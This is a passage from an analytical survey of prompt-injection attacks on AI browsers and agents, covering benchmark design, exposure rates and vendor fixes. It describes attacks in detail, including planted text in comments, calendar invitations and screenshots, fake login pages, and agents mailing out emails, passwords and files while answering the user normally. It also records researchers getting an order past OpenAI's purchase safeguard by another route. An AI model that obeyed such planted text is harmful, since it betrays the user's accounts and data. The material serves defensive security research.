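None of the five includes an attacker who buys an advertisement, though Korgul and colleagues argue that their button stands in for banners because the agent can click both. Only MUZZLE explicitly gives its attacker a website. In one of its attacks, text planted on somebody else's forum sent the agent to an imitation login page, where it entered the user's name and password. Because the planted text sent the agent there, the test does not measure how often an agent would reach a hostile page by itself.

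Defences also make assumptions about where the attacker can put text. A defence that trusts everything a site's owner writes, and screens only what visitors add, can limit the damage from comments and reviews but would not protect anyone on LayerX's puzzle page.

### When the place is too good or too bad

Tests that fix where the attacker's text appears usually put it directly in the agent's path. WASP and MUZZLE both use the Postmill forum software and give the attacker an ordinary account. WASP starts the agent on the attacker's post. In MUZZLE, the agent browses the forum, and the attacker's new posts sank out of view before the agent found them. The same access can therefore give an exposure close to 1 or close to 0, depending on where the user's task begins.

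Real sites also shorten and delete what people write. TRAP's planted text averages 787 characters, which is long for a meeting address. A user might notice it on a real calendar, and a real feed might show only the first lines. MUZZLE accounts for shortening when it ranks places to put text, and it enters a placeholder through the site's normal interface. It then replaces the placeholder with the final instructions by editing the site's stored data directly, so a spam filter or moderator has no chance to stop them.

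Calling a location "editable" can also leave unclear who can edit it. To study the effect of location, Korgul and colleagues used four places on their copy of LinkedIn: a random post in the feed, a post by the person the task concerns, that person's profile summary, and the profile's recommendations section. Anybody can write a post that might turn up in a feed. Only the profile's owner can edit the summary, so the attacker has to be the candidate a recruiter's agent is looking up, or control that candidate's account. On the real LinkedIn, a recommendation appears only after the profile's owner accepts it.

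Fixing where the attacker can put text can also limit the attacker. An attacker who finds that new posts move down the page can reply to a popular thread, reply early so that the comment stays near the top, or wait until many people are asking about the subject. WASP's attacker cannot do any of this. In Syros and colleagues' direct comparison across three sites, MUZZLE's attacks were completed in 26 of 30 runs (87%), and attacks from WASP's fixed templates were completed in six of 30 (20%).

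MUZZLE and WASP's templates differed in more than where they put the text. MUZZLE had also rewritten its text after failures, and the comparison used only goals that MUZZLE had already achieved at least once, which favours it. The contrast also varied by site, with WASP's templates succeeding in half of the runs on the classifieds site and in none on the forum. So the gap of 67 percentage points is an upper estimate of how much a better place for the text raises the success rate.

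MUZZLE chooses where to put text by watching the agent do the user's actual task. A real attacker could run a copy of a popular browser on a popular site and learn which parts of a page the browser reads, but would normally have to guess which repository or thread a given person will open. In its successful runs on the code-hosting site, MUZZLE chose the first issue that the agent would see, which is whichever issue the site lists first that day.

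Real attackers can make up for poor exposure by leaving text in many places. If each of *n* comments has an independent chance *q* of being read by a user's agent, the chance that at least one is read is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 0.001, that is 0.1% for one comment and about 63% for a thousand. The real figure for a thousand would be lower because sites often remove near-identical comments together, so the chances are not independent. A benchmark with one comment on one page leaves out the extra exposure attackers can get by posting many.

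### Planted text on real pages

Khodayari and colleagues worked from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They confirmed roughly 12,000 instances of planted text on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) across 285 of 24.8 million hosts (about one in 87,000). They then worked out by hand who had planted each instance.

| Who wrote the text | Instances | Share | Pages | Hosts |
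|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of content such as job postings and listings | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and similar places | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

Comments, the position that Brave used and that MUZZLE found most effective, supply the smallest share. That is not a reason for benchmarks to ignore them, because most of the text that site operators plant is not an attack on their visitors. Across everything they collected, including further pages from two search engines for internet-connected servers, Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,000 instances meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 meant to identify AI bots, compared with about 1,500 that tried to manipulate somebody's reputation. An operator who plants text to keep AI companies from collecting articles may have no interest in getting into visitors'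 email.

Much of this text would also never reach an AI browser's model. About 70% of the instances were in parts of the response that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. Of the operators' instances, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, which are metadata that a server sends with a page. An agent that works from a screenshot or a list of buttons and links would not normally receive headers. Software that downloads pages in bulk might keep them, which fits the operators' apparent interest in bots.

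These counts are biased in both directions. The researchers searched for nearly 4,000 known phrases, so they missed text that used none of them, and a public archive contains no private mailboxes, calendars or company projects. But the rate of one page in 124,000 gives rarely visited pages the same weight as popular ones, while a user's risk depends on the pages they open.

Khodayari and colleagues measured the effect of what they had found in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised pages with planted text in four page formats. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the planted text most often, in up to 8% of trials. When the format kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Presumably the structure helped the models distinguish the main content from an odd sentence in a comment tag or metadata field. The models only wrote summaries, so the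 trials didn't test whether planted text could make an agent act on an account.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes Comet. A classifier and a set of text patterns flagged 1.15 million pages as suspicious. After duplicates were removed, three language models cast a total of six votes on whether each page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. At least four of the six votes were yes for 58,036 pages, or 5.3% of the pages voted on. This is direct evidence of exposure, which Common Crawl cannot provide. It doesn't give the chance of exposure, because the paper does not report how many pages the agent read in total, and the 5.3% is a share of pages already flagged as suspicious.

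The finished benchmark has 38,675 attacked pages, each paired with a clean copy. Of the attacked pages, 32,187 carry text from those real pages and the rest come from an earlier version of the benchmark. The planted text appears in 18 kinds of location on 12 kinds of website, a far wider range than in WASP or TRAP. To protect privacy, Chen and colleagues rewrote everything on the pages except the planted text.

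Chen and colleagues sometimes moved the planted text from where they found it when they built BrowseSafe++. They represented each page as HTML, simplified text, the structured outline that screen readers use, and a screenshot, and the planted text had to be present in all four. If a page failed this check, or if its clean version looked suspicious, they moved the text to another part of the page and tried again, up to three times. About 30% of the remaining real-world pages dropped out at this stage. A location in BrowseSafe++ may therefore have been chosen by Chen and colleagues, not by an attacker. The screenshot requirement also excludes the kind of hidden text that made up 70% of the instances in Khodayari and colleagues' study, unless Chen and colleagues moved it into view. The two collections therefore cover different parts of the problem, and neither shows where planted text typically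 appears on the pages that people visit.

Chen and colleagues found, as the earlier trials did, that text found on real pages is weak. Agents followed it in only a few percent of tasks when the researchers replayed it unchanged. When an automated attacker revised the same text using the agent's responses, the average success rate across agents rose to 78.8%. The attacker could also move the text, so some of the increase may have come from better placement.

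## What the user must ask for, and whether the agent reads the text

Planted text has no effect until the agent reads it. In an AI browser, this exposure stage depends mostly on what the user does. In Brave's Reddit attack, the user pressed Comet's summary button. Researchers have also published attacks that begin when the user opens a link, takes a screenshot, visits a website or accepts a meeting. An attack that starts from a common action can reach more people, but only if the attacker's text is in whatever they open or ask about.

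### What the victims did

LayerX published CometJacking, an attack on Comet, in October 2025, and Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025) covered it the same day. Perplexity lets people start a conversation with its assistant by opening a web address that contains the question. LayerX put an attacker's request in such an address. When a Comet user opened one of these links, the assistant sent messages from the user's connected email account to LayerX's server. When a user opened another, it sent calendar invitations.

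The victim of LayerX's attack on Comet only had to open a link, and didn't have to ask the assistant for anything. The link could arrive in an email, or a hostile page could redirect the browser to it. The attack worked only if the user had already connected an email account or calendar to Comet, or had used the assistant for something worth stealing. Exposure depends on how likely such a user is to open the link, and people open links all day. Olejnik explains in *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* that opening the address has the same effect as typing the request. As in Koi Security's attack on the Claude extension, the instructions arrive as the user's own request, so this is not indirect prompt injection in the strict sense. LayerX reported the attack on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable".

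Chaikin and Sahib published two more of Brave's findings on 21 October 2025 in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. One concerns a Comet feature that lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. Brave put instructions in an image on a page, in text too faint for a person to notice. Comet extracted the text from the screenshot and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. In the demonstration, shown in Willison's blog post of the same title, the user asked who the author was, and the assistant followed instructions to look up the user's email address and send it to another site.

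Asking about a picture is a normal request, but people presumably do it less often than they open links or ask for summaries. The user's screenshot also has to include the attacker's image, so someone who captures only a chart elsewhere on the page is not exposed.

Brave also found that Fellou, an AI browser, resisted some hidden instructions but followed instructions in the visible text on a page. Asking Fellou to go to a website was enough for an attack, because it sent the page's content to its model even when the user had asked nothing about the page. In the demonstration, Fellou opened Brave's page, went to Gmail, read the title of a recent email and sent it to Brave's site. Brave had written the planted text for a user who wanted a summary, but the attack worked on a user who only wanted to visit the page, so the attacker did not need to guess the request correctly.

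Willison considers the Fellou attack worse than the one on Comet because asking a browser to go to a website is so ordinary. But the user had to name a site that the attacker controlled. Brave did not show the same attack working from a comment on a popular site, where the attacker would not need to attract visitors. Fellou could have reduced the exposure by sending a page to its model only when the user's request required reading it. Willison points out that Brave's post leaves it unclear whether Perplexity or Fellou fixed the faults.

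In March 2026 Zenity (2026), a company that sells security products for AI agents, announced a group of attacks called PleaseFix. Two of them begin with a calendar invitation to a Comet user. The invitation shows ordinary meeting details, with the attacker's instructions further down. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, one attack makes Comet open files on the user's computer and send their contents to the attacker. The other makes it open the user's vault in the password manager 1Password and steal passwords. According to Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, the file attack takes less than a minute. Comet still gives the user the expected reply.

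People use assistants such as Comet partly for routine errands like accepting a meeting. But they can also accept a meeting by pressing a button in their calendar, and then the agent never reads the invitation. The request is therefore ordinary among people who already let an assistant manage their calendar, who are probably far fewer than the people who open links. However, the attacker can choose whom to invite. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports the researchers' view that emails, documents, websites and uploaded files would also work for the attack, provided Comet processes them as part of a task the user has delegated.

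Published accounts differ on what the user asks for. Zenity describes a user who asks Comet to accept the meeting. In TechRadar's *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks*, the victim adds the invitation to the calendar and later asks Comet to summarise it or help prepare for it. The difference matters because a user who asks for help with the week's meetings could expose the agent to an invitation they have barely noticed. Zenity's description is closer to its demonstration.

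Zenity reported its findings to Perplexity and 1Password in October and November 2025. Perplexity changed the browser's code so that the agent could not open local files, whatever the model decided. Zenity found a gap in this block, and Perplexity released a second fix in February 2026. Comet can still read an invitation and try to follow it, so exposure is unchanged. The block acts on P(C | G), the completion stage, by putting local files out of the attacker's reach. 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask the user before filling in passwords, but users have to switch these on.

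### The zero-click label

A zero-click attack normally means one that works without any action by the victim. For example, the arrival of a message on a phone may be enough. Zenity calls PleaseFix zero-click and writes in its announcement that "No prompts or user interaction are required." But according to the preceding sentence of the announcement, the attack starts when a user asks the agent to perform a routine task.

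Zenity Labs' technical post *PerplexedBrowser* explains the "zero-click" label as meaning that everything after the request to accept the meeting happens without further user interaction. TechRadar takes the label to mean that the victim doesn't have to run a malicious command or program. Both statements are true of PleaseFix, but neither makes it a zero-click attack in the usual sense.

Press coverage of CometJacking made a similar claim. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* quotes an account in which the attack needs no user interaction and the attacker only has to expose targeted users to a crafted link. LayerX itself says that the attacker has to get a user to open the link, so it would be accurate to say only that the user doesn't have to ask the assistant for anything. Koi Security's attack on the Claude extension came closer to needing no interaction, because the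 user only had to open the attacker's page.

Labeling the attack as needing no user action changes the estimate of how many people are exposed. Suppose an attacker sends invitations to 1,000 Comet users. If the attack needed no action, all 1,000 would be exposed. If one recipient in 20 asks Comet to deal with the invitation, 50 are exposed, and the attacker can do little to raise that number except make the meeting more attractive.

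An attack would deserve the label if the assistant read the attacker's text without anyone asking it to. This could happen in a browser that checks the user's mail on a schedule. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this in assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any link mentioned in a conversation. The preview's title and description go into the model's input even if the user never asked the assistant to look at the page. The paper calls attacks through this route implicit prompt injection.

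### How tests make sure the agent reads the text

Most benchmarks leave out the user's part in exposing the agent to planted text. They are designed to measure how an agent reacts to that text, and a run in which the agent never encounters it costs as much as any other without measuring the reaction. WASP avoids such runs by starting every run on the page that contains the planted text. Other tests put the text directly into the model's input.

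*Silent Egress* is a clear example of direct insertion. Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, built a small agent around qwen2.5:7b, an open model that can run on an ordinary computer. In every run, the user sent the same request to summarise the page. The software fetched a page written by the researchers and put its text into the model's input alongside a secret, such as an access key for an online service. The agent could also make web requests, and the researchers' server recorded any that reached it.

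The researchers varied where on the page the text appeared (title, description, body or link text) and whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects. They also compared attacks that asked for a single request with attacks that needed several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). Their detailed results add up to 238 of 240 runs for the single-request attacks and 185 of 240 for the attacks that needed several. In 120 further runs on harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked normal.

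P(T) and P(E | T) are both 1 here by design, so the 88% estimates what happens after the agent has read the text, not how often users would lose a secret.

The 88% is hard to transfer to other agents, even as an estimate of what happens once an agent has read the attack text. Lan and colleagues describe their set-up as favourable to the attacker, because the secret was already in the model's input and the agent's instructions covered almost nothing except how to use its tools. They also call their success rates a lower bound, because they used simple attack texts. Even so, the rate is probably far too high for a current commercial browser. Khodayari and colleagues also tested models with a request for a summary, and their 13 models followed text from real pages in at most 8% of trials. Lan and colleagues suggest that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions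 more reliably, but they did not test any.

They tested each defence in 30 runs. Adding a rule to ignore instructions from web content reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 67%. Putting markers around the page's text made no difference with this model, and combining the rule with the markers reduced the rate to 57%. Blocking requests to any site not on an approved list reduced the rate to zero, although the model tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs. As with Perplexity's block on local files, this protection took effect only after the agent had read and followed the text.

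### Two denominators

When a test does not guarantee exposure, its designers can calculate a success rate in two ways. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, reaches the planted text in 40 of them and carries out the attack in 10. The success rate is 10% of all runs and 25% of exposed runs. The two are related by

P(C | T) = P(E | T) × P(C | E)

which in this example is 0.10 = 0.40 × 0.25.

The 10% figure measures how often this agent, given these tasks and with text in this place, ends up doing what the attacker wants. The 25% figure is the right one for testing whether a new filter or model makes the agent less likely to obey text it has read, and a better starting point for estimating risk in settings where users may come across planted text more or less often.

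Confusing the two rates can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second agent is worse at navigation, and in 100 runs it reaches the attacker's text 10 times and carries out the attack in five. Its rate is 5% of all runs, half the first agent's, but 50% of the runs in which it reaches the text, twice the first agent's. A buyer who saw only the overall rates would choose the second agent, even though it is more likely to carry out the attack once it reaches the text. If its maker improved only its navigation, its overall rate would rise.

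The rate among exposed runs is less precise than the rate among all runs because it is based on fewer runs. In the example, the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 40% for exposed runs, compared with about 6% to 17% for all runs. Exposed runs may also be unrepresentative. Longer tasks take the agent to more pages, so they are more likely to expose it to planted text, and agents may follow that text more or less often in long tasks than in short ones. Readers can work out both rates if a report gives the number of runs, exposures and successes.

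### Equal exposure for different agents

*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to benchmarks for agents that operate phone apps. These benchmarks usually put the planted text at a fixed step of a fixed task. Agents may take different routes through the same task, and one that never opens the screen with the text is scored "safe" without being tested. Web agents can also take different routes, so the argument applies to browsers too.

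Jin and colleagues measured how often this happens with 83 attack cases across 12 apps and three agents. Two of the agents used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one alone and one with a smaller model to locate items on the screen. The third, GUI-Owl, is a small open model designed to run on a device. A person with a security background worked through each task and chose the fixed positions for the text. The researchers compared these with positions chosen by their system, MobileProbe, which records the route each agent takes without an attack and then places the text on that route.

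| Where the text went | Gemini missed it | Gemini with helper model missed it | GUI-Owl missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position chosen by a person | 13.3% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| Position taken from another agent's route | 12.0% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Position on the agent's own route | 4.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Some misses remained in the last row because an agent can take a different route when it repeats the same task.

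These gaps are large enough to distort a ranking. If GUI-Owl and Gemini with its helper model each followed the text in half of the runs where they saw it, the fixed positions would give them scores of about 39% and 44%, and GUI-Owl, the small model, would look safer because it got lost more often. Jin and colleagues' other results suggest that GUI-Owl is easier to attack. With the text on each agent's own route and attack texts adapted from earlier benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 34.5% of GUI-Owl's runs and 7% to 8% of the Gemini agents' runs. Misses still explain only a small part of the variation in these scores. When MobileProbe could revise its text over up to 15 trials per task, success rose to about 85% for all three agents.

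Equal exposure makes agents easier to compare, but it gives the attacker help that a real attacker may lack. Someone who posts a message usually cannot record the victim's phone agent doing the same task beforehand. Jin and colleagues also kept only tasks that could lead to exposure. For attacks through ordinary text, such as emails and product reviews, they kept the 44 of 117 tasks that took an agent to a page where an outsider's text could appear. MobileProbe's 85% therefore applies to tasks already suitable for an attack.

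Their definition of success is also a problem. In some cases the attacker aims to make the user's own task fail, and the main check is whether it failed. Even without an attack, the Gemini agents failed more than 40% of their tasks and GUI-Owl failed more than 70%, so some failures that had nothing to do with the text may count as successful attacks. The equation above doesn't hold for such cases.

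### Text that comes later in the task

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi moved the planted text to later points in the task and recorded whether the agent got that far. The study has 20 scenarios, such as finding this week's meetings or summarising a financial report. The agent runs on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini and calls tools such as a calendar lookup or a file reader. Each scenario has an intended sequence of three tools. Rashidi added the attacker's text to the output of one tool at a time, from the first position to the fifth. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen target, such as an email address, appeared in one of the agent's actions.

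| Position of the text | Never reached | Reached but not followed | Followed | Success, all runs | Success, exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each row has 20 runs. Of the 82 failed attacks, 63 failed because the agent never read the injected text, and 19 because it read the text but did not follow it. Most of the drop in successful attacks therefore comes from the agent not reading the text. In one scenario, the user asks about the week's meetings. When the text was in the calendar, the agent read it and emailed the attacker. When the text was in the contact list, the agent answered from the calendar and never read the contact list.

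Success fell from 60% to 20% between the first two positions mostly because the agent reached the text less often, which a single rate doesn't show. Among runs that reached the text, success fell only from 67% (12 of 18 runs) to 57% (four of seven). The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are weak evidence of resistance, because no scenario needed that many tools and the agent met the text there only when it made extra calls, in five of 40 runs. Raising the limit on the agent's steps from five to seven produced no successes at these positions, since the agent normally stopped once it had an answer.

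Agents may also become harder to divert as a task goes on. The success rate among exposed runs fell with each later position, and Rashidi suggests that ordinary results from earlier steps make an unrelated instruction seem out of place. The rate could also have fallen because tasks long enough to reach the later positions differ from short ones. There are too few runs to tell, since the drop from 57% to 29% is a difference of two runs. Rashidi also inferred exposure from the number of tools the agent had used, without checking that the agent had called the one with the text. Some of the 19 runs recorded as reached but not followed may never have contained the text, in which case the rates for exposed runs are too low.

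Rashidi repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and no attack succeeded at any position. At the first position, the agent used no tools in nine of the 20 runs, so it could not have read the text. In the other 11, it used at least one tool and did not follow the text. The true success rate there could still be as high as 16% if all 20 runs count as tests, or about 26% if only the 11 do. Rashidi warns that Haiku's rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if the agent had to use its tools every time. The 11 runs don't support that, because an agent that followed the text about two-thirds of the time would almost certainly have done so at least once.

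Brave's three attacks, Zenity's two and those in WASP all put the planted text in the first thing the agent read for the user, which corresponds to the first position. Rashidi proposes that cleaning only the first tool's output would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks, but an attacker can put the text elsewhere when the task is certain to take the agent past that output. In three of the file scenarios, the agent had to search for a document before it could read it. Planted text succeeded in all three at the second position and in one at the first. A request to find and summarise a report works the same way in a browser, where the agent reads the search results first and the attacker's page second.

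## Logged-in accounts, permissions and confirmation requests

An agent that has started to follow planted text can do only what the browser and the user's accounts allow. Most of the attacks described so far depended on an account that the victim was already logged in to, such as the Gmail account in Brave's Reddit attack or the GitHub account in LayerX's puzzle. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) likewise places the password-vault attack in PleaseFix "within authenticated sessions". Zenity's theft of local files is an exception, because reading local files doesn't require signing in to an account.

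Let S stand for the event that the session the attacker needs is open. If the attack cannot finish without that session, the completion factor splits in two:

P(C | G) = P(S | G) × P(C | G, S)

The first term depends on the user's habits and the browser's settings, and the second depends on the agent. A tester who signs the agent in beforehand sets the first term to 1.

Product design also affects whether an agent can reach logged-in accounts. According to Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser*, OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Agent worked in a browser on a remote computer, while Atlas put the model into the user's own browser, where people keep their everyday sessions.

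### Zenity's Black Hat study

In August 2026, Zenity presented a wider study of AI browsers at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that the study found more than 20 issues in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists the products as ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, Edge and Comet. The count is of separate issues and does not measure how often any attack works.

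In the best-known case, a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter from a post on X. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, a planted comment in the thread sent Atlas to a page with further instructions. Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was signed in, read the contact list and messaged every contact. The messages came from the user's own session, so the attacker didn't need to breach WhatsApp.

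The attacker needed an X account and a web page. The user had to give Atlas a task involving that thread while WhatsApp Web was open in the same browser. Atlas also had to be free to use the user's sessions and send messages without the user stopping it.

The message asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could in principle spread. But a recipient would pass it on only if they also asked a vulnerable agent to sign them up, in a browser with WhatsApp Web open. If each affected user has 200 contacts, the attack grows only when more than one recipient in 200 does this. Atlas had a small share of the browser market, so sustained spread seems unlikely, although the 200 contacts would still receive the message.

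In a second case, Atlas changed the delivery address on a signed-in Amazon account and put a tablet in the cart. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent when it tried to complete the purchase, but the researchers later got the order placed by another route. Even if the order had never been placed, the attacker's address could have stayed in the account. A confirmation request for the purchase alone would not have prevented the address change or the WhatsApp messages.

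SecurityWeek also describes attacks on the Claude extension for Chrome.

| Product | What the user asked for | Session the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | To sign up for a newsletter from a post on X | WhatsApp Web | A message to every contact |
| Atlas | Not reported | Amazon | Address changed, tablet in the cart, purchase stopped at first |
| Claude in Chrome | A summary of the latest emails | Gmail and Google Drive | Emails copied, files shared with the attacker |
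| Claude in Chrome | Not reported | Gmail | Slack and X accounts taken over |

In the last row, the attacker starts a sign-in or password reset at Slack or X, and the agent finds the code in Gmail and passes it on. The victim's browser doesn't need to be signed in to Slack or X, so staying signed in to email alone can be enough to expose every account that sends its codes there.

Zenity reported the Claude attacks to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified the reports as "informative". Zenity reported the Atlas attacks to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged them. In August, SecurityWeek described both sets of findings as unpatched. According to Gulf News, OpenAI replied that prompt injection is an area of active research, that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, and that the same protections now cover browsing in the newer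 ChatGPT app.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI could have made such attacks less likely to work without removing the ability to act on one site after reading another, which the attacks rely on. OpenAI did not say in its reply whether the WhatsApp attack still worked after the updates. OpenAI had already announced that it would discontinue Atlas on 9 August 2026 in favour of a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and more browsing features in its desktop app, so a retest would have to use a different product.

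Zenity has a commercial interest in these findings. In its summary of the conference (Zenity, 2026), the study appears alongside news that the company had raised $125 million to expand its business. Zenity also reports that some vendors quickly released fixes, while others treated the behaviour as intended.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

In the University of Washington study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked the narrower question of how much of the same-origin policy is left if planted text takes control of an agent. They ran their tests in late January and early February 2026 and presented them at a workshop in April. The university later publicised the results.

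They built test pages on two domains about an invented person called Alice. The outer page said that she liked cats, and a frame, which is a page embedded from the other domain, said that she liked horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked about the outer page, it had read across the boundary between the domains. Websites use frames for advertisements and payment forms, among other things.

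| Browser | Read a frame from another site | Read other sites' tabs | Typed into a page when the user asked | Followed instructions on a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
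| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The agents in the first four rows can read content from one site and type it into another, which an attacker needs to steal data across sites. Edge's agent read other sites' tabs without asking but couldn't type into pages, so an attacker couldn't send the data out this way. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, and Edge came out in the safer group, but the differences in the table explain that result, so there is no need to suspect favouritism.

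The working demonstration used Atlas in Agent Mode. A user opened a page that embedded another site's page, then asked for a summary. The agent summarised both pages and typed the result into a form on the outer page, and the form submitted itself to the researchers' server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it.

For a hostile outer page to steal anything valuable from a page embedded in it, the embedded site, such as the user's bank, would have to allow other sites to embed its pages. The browser would also have to send the user's cookies to the embedded page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that modern sites and browsers usually prevent this. A hostile advertisement inside a webmail page doesn't face this obstacle, because the private content is in the outer page, which the user opened normally. The attacker would have to buy the ad space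 and get the malicious text past the advertising network.

Information can cross between sites through the agent's conversation and memory as well as through frames. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each website as a separate trust zone holding private data, and the agent's conversation and memory as another zone. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet near the end of their tests about all the animals Alice liked, it listed animals from several earlier pages. A false statement on a hostile page could enter a later answer in the same way, without any instruction to the agent. They describe a fake bank page whose phone number the agent later gives to the user as genuine.

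### The objection that there was no full attack

OpenAI objected that the report lacked a full attack, and Perplexity may have done the same. The paper records no reply from Perplexity, but the University of Washington later said that Perplexity had also declined the report, and Origo, a Hungarian news site, attributes this objection to both companies. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Google, Microsoft and Brave did, and Roesner described the exchanges with them as really good.

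The objection is correct about what the study demonstrated. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call their planted text simplified, and they found no text that worked on Comet, Chrome with Gemini or Claude for Chrome. In their basic test of whether an agent would obey a page, the user told the agent to take any actions the page specified. An agent that did so was following the user's request, so Atlas's "yes" in the last column is weak evidence that it would obey a page against the user's wishes. This may also explain why Zenity's researchers, who attacked the browsers without such an instruction from the user, considered Atlas the best protected of the products they tested.

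But the study was about what happens after an injection succeeds, which the objection doesn't address. Other researchers have shown successful injections on these products. Brave did so on Comet in 2025, and Zenity reported its full attack on Atlas to OpenAI in January 2026, around the time of the university's tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection will remain a problem for models. A company that accepts this has reason to care what a hijacked agent can reach, even if the person reporting it has not written a convincing injection.

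The study doesn't estimate P(G | E), the chance that an agent acts on planted text it has read, so a vendor can't use it alone to rank the four browsers by risk or decide which fault to fix first. An agent with wide access that almost never follows planted text could be safer than one with less access that often does. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a behaviour if they saw it once, and otherwise repeated the attempt at least three times. An agent that complied 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not complying in any of three attempts, so a "no" in the table may hide a fairly common behaviour.

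A restriction built into the browser is more reliable than a model's refusal. Firefox's agent receives only the text that the browser copies when the user presses a summary button. That text leaves out frames, so no instruction on the page can make the agent read one. Claude cited its security rules when it refused to follow the page's instructions, but different wording or a later model might produce a different result.

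### Attacks that ask for credentials

Some attacks don't need an open session because the agent supplies the login details itself. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on copies of 80 real web pages, with 1,175 ordinary tasks such as searching for information. They added a pop-up to each page that presented signing in as necessary and had a button leading to a login page run by the attacker. The attacker did not know the user's task or which model the agent used. Each run started in a fresh browser with no open sessions.

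The agents clicked through to the false login page in 93% of runs and entered sensitive information there in 86% of all runs, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. This means that about 92% of the runs that reached the page ended with the agent entering sensitive information. The equivalent rates for WASP's agents were far lower. Filling in a form is much easier for an agent than finding its way through a project's settings, so the same tendency to follow planted text can do more damage when the attacker's goal is simple.

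Guo and colleagues also tested different agent software with the same model, GPT-4o. Depending on the software, the agent reached the login page in 84% to 94% of runs and entered information in 68% to 89%. The choice of software therefore affected whether the agent entered information more than whether it reached the page.

The agent could give away personal data because the researchers had put invented details into its task. This favors the attacker, since a user who asks an AI browser to look up train times doesn't normally include their password. An attacker would need a user who had typed such details into the conversation, a browser that remembered them, or an agent with access to a password manager. A password manager normally offers a saved password only on the site it belongs to, which would help against an imitation page at another address. Comet refused to type into password fields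 in the university's tests, though that would not protect a name, an address or a card number.

The test also placed the agent on the attacker's copy of the page, so the 86% doesn't account for the difficulty of getting the agent there. But Guo and colleagues gave the attacker no open sessions or saved passwords to use, and many real users have them.

LoginTrap suggests a limit to signed-out modes, in which the agent browses without the user's sessions. Such a mode would have stopped the WhatsApp attack, but it can't stop an agent from typing in information it already has. It might also make a false login request more believable, because the agent is in fact signed out.

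### Attacks that stay on one site

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) defines cross-site prompting as planted text on an otherwise harmless site that misuses that site's own features. In its example, a review on a shopping site tells the agent to reply to the review with the user's credit card details. A link to another site is outside the definition, so "cross-site" in a paper's title doesn't always mean that the attack moves between websites. The name comes from cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a hostile script runs inside somebody else's page.

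The Prismata defence uses a language model to decide whether the user's task requires each button, link or field on a page. The model bases each decision on the task and the chain of page elements that contains the item. Text elsewhere on the page is hidden from it, so a hostile review normally can't influence the decision about the account settings button. Prismata also removes or restricts content written by users and advertisers. The defence limits the damage from an open session without signing the user out. For example, an agent buying a tie can still use the cart but can't use the password settings.

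The defence reduced the average success rate of three kinds of pop-up attack from 85.5% to 0.7% against an agent using GPT-5.4-mini. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, for instance by clicking a link in the pop-up.

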